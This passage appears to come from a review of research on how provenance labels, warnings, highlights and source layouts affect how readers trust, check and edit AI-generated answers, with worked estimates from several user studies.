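The ratings from this study allow a rough estimate of what happens when the display makes mistakes. Suppose readers follow it whether or not it is right. That is a plausible starting point, since they couldn't distinguish the texts without it. A true text then averages 8.08 with the correct display and 3.93 with the wrong one, and the reverse holds for a fabricated text. If the display is wrong for a share *e* of each kind, then:

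gap = 4.15 × (1 − 2*e*)

| Share of wrong displays | True texts | Fabricated texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |
| 10% | 7.67 | 4.35 | 3.32 |
| 20% | 7.25 | 4.76 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 6.84 | 5.18 | 1.66 |
| 46.5% | 6.15 | 5.86 | 0.29 |

At 30%, the display is no better than the banner. The display in the last row, which separates true from false texts as poorly as the real program did (AUC 0.535), provides almost none of the benefit.

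The averages also obscure the harm in individual cases. Suppose there are 900 true texts and 100 fabricated ones, and the display is wrong about 10% of each group. It would mark 90 true texts and 90 fabricated ones as unverified, so half the texts with a warning would be true. It would also mark 10 fabricated texts as verified, and readers would rate those at about 8.1, compared with 6.3 without the display.

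Real readers might catch some errors, or stop trusting the display after noticing a few. Zhang's team list false "verified" signals as an important next test. There is already some evidence from research on AI-written fact-checks. *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which ChatGPT could accurately identify false headlines, but its verdicts did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones.

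### What readers assume about unmarked statements

Labeling some statements can also change how much people believe the unlabeled ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this can happen even if readers reason perfectly. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false. Fact-checkers examine 40, 20 true and 20 false, and put a warning on the false ones. That leaves 80 without a warning, of which 50 are true. A reader should therefore raise their belief in an unmarked headline from 50% to 62.5%.

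This is correct on average, but the 30 false headlines that nobody checked gain as much credibility as the true ones. Readers who think fact-checkers examine nearly everything will find them even more credible.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the false headlines. The warning modestly lowered belief in those six, but this group rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing.

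Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy, marking some true headlines as "TRUE". In the example above, this would mark the 20 true headlines that fact-checkers had examined. Half of the 60 remaining headlines would be true, so a missing mark would no longer indicate whether a headline was true. In the experiment, the extra marks eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect for images. In two experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political posts, and when only some of the AI-generated images had a label, they thought the unlabeled images were more authentic. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) reports the same worry about marks within a text, but in a single comment from a user of a tool that highlights possible fallacies in web pages. The findings on headlines and images may not apply to AI answers,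 because the sentences of an answer depend on each other, while headlines and images are separate items.

For AI answers, the effect would matter most if a system marked only its inferences. Suppose 30 of 100 sentences are inferences and the system marks half of them. A reader who assumes that every unmarked sentence comes straight from a source will be wrong about 15 of the remaining 85.

A model that labels every sentence can still mislabel some. If it missed an inference, it would label the sentence "paraphrased", which is probably more misleading than no label. The remedy in the headline experiment worked because unchecked headlines stayed unmarked. A labeling system could copy this by adding a fifth option, "not checked", for sentences whose label it can't confirm.

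### When readers discount true statements

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) and *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) both describe earlier research in which general warnings about misinformation also made people doubt accurate headlines. The second paper cites a comparison of general warnings with corrections of specific false headlines, which found no such harm from the corrections. By analogy, marking one inferred sentence should cause less doubt about accurate statements than a notice above the whole answer that it "may contain inferences".

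But even a specific mark can be too strong. In the ratings that Worledge's team collected, the sources did not fully support 3% of quoted sentences with citations and 12% of entailed ones. If we assume for simplicity that the supported sentences are correct and the rest are wrong, readers should be 97% sure of a quoted sentence and 88% sure of an entailed one.

Without labels, readers might be 97% sure of both a sentence taken from a source and one the AI inferred. If inferred sentences are correct 88% of the time, that is nine percentage points too high for the inferred one. If the label "inferred" lowers readers' belief in that sentence to 88%, their calibration is perfect. If it lowers their belief to 60%, they are 28 points too low, which is worse than having no label. The label improves calibration only if their belief ends up between 79% and 97%.

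If readers trust a sentence less when it is labeled as an inference, most of the sentences they doubt will be correct, since 88 of every 100 inferred sentences in this example are. Readers can't tell from the label alone which 12 are wrong. Stating the assumption behind an inference, such as Mara Lind's age at enrollment, could help them tell.

### Labels about who wrote the text

Many of the published experiments concern labels such as "AI-generated", which give the author rather than the evidence. Their results vary widely:

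- *Less belief in everything.* In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of true and false headlines alike. People did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".
- *No effect on persuasion.* Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports on a test with over 1,500 Americans. Most believed the label, but the messages persuaded them just as well.
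- *Worse calibration.* The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes an experiment on social media posts about science. The label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible.

The "Made with AI" banner in the study by Zhang's team seemed to improve calibration, though the uneven topics make that result uncertain.

Labeling a text as human-written can also mislead readers. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, and different groups saw the same comments with different authorship labels or none. Fallacious comments averaged about 3.4 out of 5 when labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, and 2.4 to 2.6 when labeled as written mainly or entirely by AI, or when unlabeled. Sound comments got similar ratings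 in every group.

In this case the human label made people more lenient toward bad reasoning, and they spent less time on the comments. The AI label did not make people discount good reasoning. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, so every group that saw a different label was misinformed about who wrote them.

An authorship label applies to a whole text, so it can't help readers choose between two sentences in the same answer. The word "opinion" above a newspaper column has much the same limit. A support label can differ from sentence to sentence and directs readers to evidence they can examine.

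The label "own knowledge" falls between the two. It describes where a statement came from, and readers may take it to mean only "the AI wrote this". If so, they might discount correct background information, as people did with headlines, or ignore the label, as people did with political messages. This is another reason to prefer the wording "not in the sources".

### No test of all four labels

None of these experiments tested whether people judge statements better when an answer marks each one as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or drawn from the AI's own knowledge. Li and Aral came closest to testing sentence-level labels, but they used two colors and measured trust in the whole answer. Zhang's team measured belief in true and false texts, but with one display for each text. Neither study distinguished a paraphrase from an inference.

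A proper test would ask people to rate individual sentences, some true and some false, with and without the labels. Every topic would have to appear in every condition. Some labels would also have to be wrong, about as often as a real model's are, because a test with perfect labels would exaggerate the benefit.

The test would also need many people. A group of 81 was enough to detect a gap of about four points on a scale of ten, but the effect of references in the larger experiment was less than a tenth of a point on a scale of seven. The difference between "paraphrased" and "inferred" could be just as small, so a small study that found no effect would not show that the labels were useless. Researchers would also have to record what people do as well as their ratings, since someone who doubts a sentence may still leave it unchanged in a document they are editing.

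## Experiments on readers: checking and editing

Some researchers have recorded what people do with an AI answer, including the links they click, the edits they make and the errors they catch.

### Less trust, but no clear change in editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for asking a chatbot about research papers. A language model splits both the papers and each answer into separate claims, then matches the two sets. The interface highlights the claims in the answer. Teal cards beside the answer show claims from the papers that it includes, and red cards show relevant claims it leaves out. Clicking a highlighted claim brings up the matching card and its evidence.

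Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used both PaperTrail and a plainer interface, where they could click a highlighted sentence to see its source text. With each interface, they had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word draft that a language model had written from four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism.

| Average | Plain interface | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
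|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

PaperTrail made people warier of the model, but they kept about as much of its draft as they did with the plain interface.

### How the reliance score works

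Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance by comparing the draft *x* with the edited text *y*:

reliance = 1 − LD(*x*, *y*) / max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

LD is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the texts in words. Before counting, software reduces words to their dictionary forms and removes common ones such as "the", but keeps "not". A score of 1 means the person made no edits that count.

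Suppose the draft says "Lind was not in the trial", and only "Lind", "not" and "trial" count. If an editor adds "probably", the longer text has four counted words and the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the editor deletes "not" instead, the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The scores are close, although the first edit adds caution and the second reverses the meaning.

In a longer text, correcting a few errors barely changes the score. If 160 words of a 300-word draft count toward the score, correcting three wrong figures gives 0.98, which looks like almost complete reliance, while replacing 40 words purely for style gives 0.75. People could therefore have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without a visible change in their scores. The researchers did not judge whether the edits improved the drafts, so we don't know whether keeping most of the text was a mistake.

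Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease.

### Why lower trust may not have led to more editing

One explanation from Martin-Boyle and colleagues is that learning the interface took attention away from the writing. Over half the participants mentioned the time limit, and one admitted they "depended on the AI more" because of it. Prepared questions had instant answers, but the system took about 90 seconds to answer each typed question, so four of those would have used six of the 20 minutes. But participants rated the workload almost the same with PaperTrail (4.12) as without it (4.10).

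Participants may also have distrusted the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about its mistakes, and so left a sentence alone because they saw no warning. The trust questions were only about the model, and the researchers suspect that some participants did not distinguish the model from the interface.

Or PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, with opposite effects on their editing. Reliance varied more between people with PaperTrail than with the plain interface. People who trusted the model more also edited less with the plain interface (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no correlation with PaperTrail (0.06). Both findings fit this explanation, though correlations from 26 people are imprecise.

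The task's design suggests a simpler reason. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the draft that people were editing. Someone who noticed a problem in an answer still had to work out whether the draft had the same problem and where.

The marks could also be wrong. In the researchers' tests, the program that extracts claims found 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. A claim could look unsupported because the model had made it up or because the program had missed the evidence, and readers could not easily tell which.

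The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants for rushing through without using the features, typing gibberish, or reporting that delays had kept them from engaging. They made these decisions without looking at the trust or reliance scores. But a real workplace also has people who ignore the marks or give up waiting, so the drop in trust may apply only to people willing to use the interface.

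### How often people open a source

The NASA staff knew they were testing a tool for checking answers. Most people who use AI answers aren't prompted to check them, and they rarely look at the sources.

| Who | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| American adults using Google | Clicking a source cited in an AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| People asking ChatGPT their own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
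| Students judging the accuracy of chatbot answers | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |

The Google figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 adults let Pew track their browsing, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

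Pew repeated the searches in April to see what the summaries contained and counted clicks only on the first three cited links, so the true click rate for cited sources may be somewhat higher than 1%. Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that people still clicked less on pages with summaries after allowing for the wording of the search and differences between users. This partly answers the objection, but browsing records can't prove that the summaries caused the drop.

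An experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives better evidence of the cause. They studied 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, and that users were no more satisfied.

Google has since begun to give website owners their own click rates. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, of the rates owners had shared by early December 2026, some were worse than those for ordinary search and others were better. These rates don't yet provide a reliable average.

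The ChatGPT figure in the table is from the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues. People checked few answers, but 83 of the 197 who saw citations checked at least one. This helps explain why surveys, which count people who check rather than answers checked, give higher numbers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through to links, but someone who does so once a month could truthfully say yes.

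Asking people to judge accuracy did not make checking common either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students answers from nine chatbots and told them to evaluate each answer's accuracy, but did not mention the references. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and most systems received satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. The group was small and the chatbots date from July 2025, but the result suggests that policies relying on readers to follow links may fail.

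A low click rate isn't always a problem. Someone who asks for a film's release date may reasonably accept a small risk of error. A low rate matters more when the answer goes into a medical record or a legal document.

### Passages or explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for people who check AI answers. Its 162 American participants saw 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

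Three groups of 54 people each received a different aid. The first received the full article, and the second received the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third received a short explanation from a language model and could not see the article.

| Result | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
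| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in the errors they caught. The estimates in the last two rows follow from the averages above them. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that people catch, and 30% of all answers are wrong, then:

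*c* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the group shown explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.41. These people rarely rejected a correct answer but accepted about three of every five wrong ones. Irons and colleagues also measured accuracy on the wrong answers directly and found it significantly lower in this group than in the other two.

A developer could easily miss this problem. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, about 95% of judgments would be correct with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs. Explanations would look like the best aid, even though readers would still miss most of the errors.

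The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the prompt asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, though the model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have misled fewer people.

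The differences in accuracy depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. People with three paragraphs fell in between, but their difference from the full-article group could be due to chance. They also rejected more of these longer answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain everything they needed.

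No single passage states the conclusion of a labeled inference. If a system showed only the sentence about Mara Lind's age, a reader might reject the correct conclusion that she was not in the trial. The system needs to show both source sentences and the assumption that connects them.

The results describe people who used the aid, because Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses on an article if the participant had not opened the PDF or had opened fewer than four of its five explanations or sets of paragraphs. People rarely click links, so an aid that readers have to open may help much less in ordinary use.

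### Where the source appears

A system can also display the source without requiring a click. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four layouts while 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI research assistant. Everyone had to cite at least four sources. The last column shows how often people went straight from writing to looking at the sources.

| Layout | Times the mouse moved over a source card | Sources opened | Total reading time | From writing to sources |
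|---|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 32% |
| Card that appears over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 39% |
| List below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 42% |
| Sidebar level with the citations | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 52% |

People with the sidebar looked back at the sources most often while writing. Some of the difference in mouse movements is probably accidental, because the cards in the sidebar and the lower list were always on screen. Few people opened full sources with any layout, but those with the hidden list opened the most. Clicking may have been their easiest way to see what a source said, while people with the other layouts could read an extract on the card.

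The essays suggest that the sidebar helped only when the AI gave many citations. When it gave few, an automatic grader scored the sidebar group lower on critical thinking than the group with the hidden list. As citations increased, the sidebar group's scores rose relative to the other group's. He and Liu think the sidebar divided people's attention at first but saved them from having to remember many sources.

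The layout did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, but visible sources may still persuade people. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared similar layouts and found that only the sidebar increased agreement with claims about the topic. A passage next to a claim makes checking easier, but it can also make the claim more convincing to someone who only glances at the passage.

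### Marking only the risky places

PaperTrail marked many claims, including those that matched the papers. A system could instead mark only the places where an error is likely.

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) had bilingual readers look for serious translation errors, with or without highlights on the phrases whose meaning differed between the two texts. Readers with highlights found more errors. The improvement was statistically significant for errors of negation, such as a missing "not", which readers without highlights often overlooked. A dropped qualifier in a paraphrase is similarly small and easy to miss.

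*HoT* found that highlighting the facts a model relied on made readers faster but more inclined to accept its answer. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

Marking uncertain words has mixed results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which highlighting text by confidence helped users catch errors. They also cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and did not consistently help them rely on the right answers.

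A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to its errors. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool gave a real figure for a car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the question required the total with them down. Asking the model to show its work helped participants notice inconsistencies that a color based on confidence alone could not explain.

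### Errors without a highlight

Readers may place undeserved trust in text without a highlight, as they did in unmarked headlines. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty about parts of an answer, warns of this. Methods that compare several answers to the same question are weakest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because the claim then looks certain and gets no highlight.

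In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), an automatic detector flagged at least part of 7,542 (74.9%) of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the other 2,524 as annotator errors. Excluding those, the detector missed about 900 of 8,450 passages, or 11%. The most common real misses were overgeneralizations, where a claim goes further than its source. Provenance labels should reveal this kind of unmarked inference.

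Whether the missed errors outweigh the benefit depends on how much people would have checked without highlights. Suppose an answer has 100 sentences, 10 of them wrong, and a system highlights 20 sentences, including 9 of the wrong ones. If readers recognize every error they check, the results are:

| Sentences the reader checks | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 2 on average |
| The 20 highlighted ones | 9 |
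| All 100 | 10 |

Highlights help a hurried reader a lot, but they slightly harm a careful reader who stops checking the unhighlighted text. The click rates suggest that hurried readers are far more common. For a document such as a drug protocol, where one missed error could be serious, someone should still check every sentence.

### A display for someone editing the answer

These experiments support showing only a few marks, on the statements most likely to need checking, with the evidence beside them. In the answer about Lind, the system could label all four sentences but show only two labels by default: "Inferred" on the sentence saying she was not in the trial, and "Not in the sources" on the remark about consent rules. Readers could choose to reveal the labels on the quotation and the paraphrase.

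These marks would not depend on the model's confidence, so a confident but mistaken inference would still get one if the model labeled it correctly. The two source sentences would appear next to the inference, followed by the assumption about Lind's age. Readers would see the weak point without opening a link.

If someone copied the answer into a report, they would have to copy the marks too. An editor could then find out Lind's age at enrollment, add "if she was still 15", or delete the sentence. Nobody has tested this combination, and the evidence for its parts comes from different tasks, such as checking translations and writing essays.
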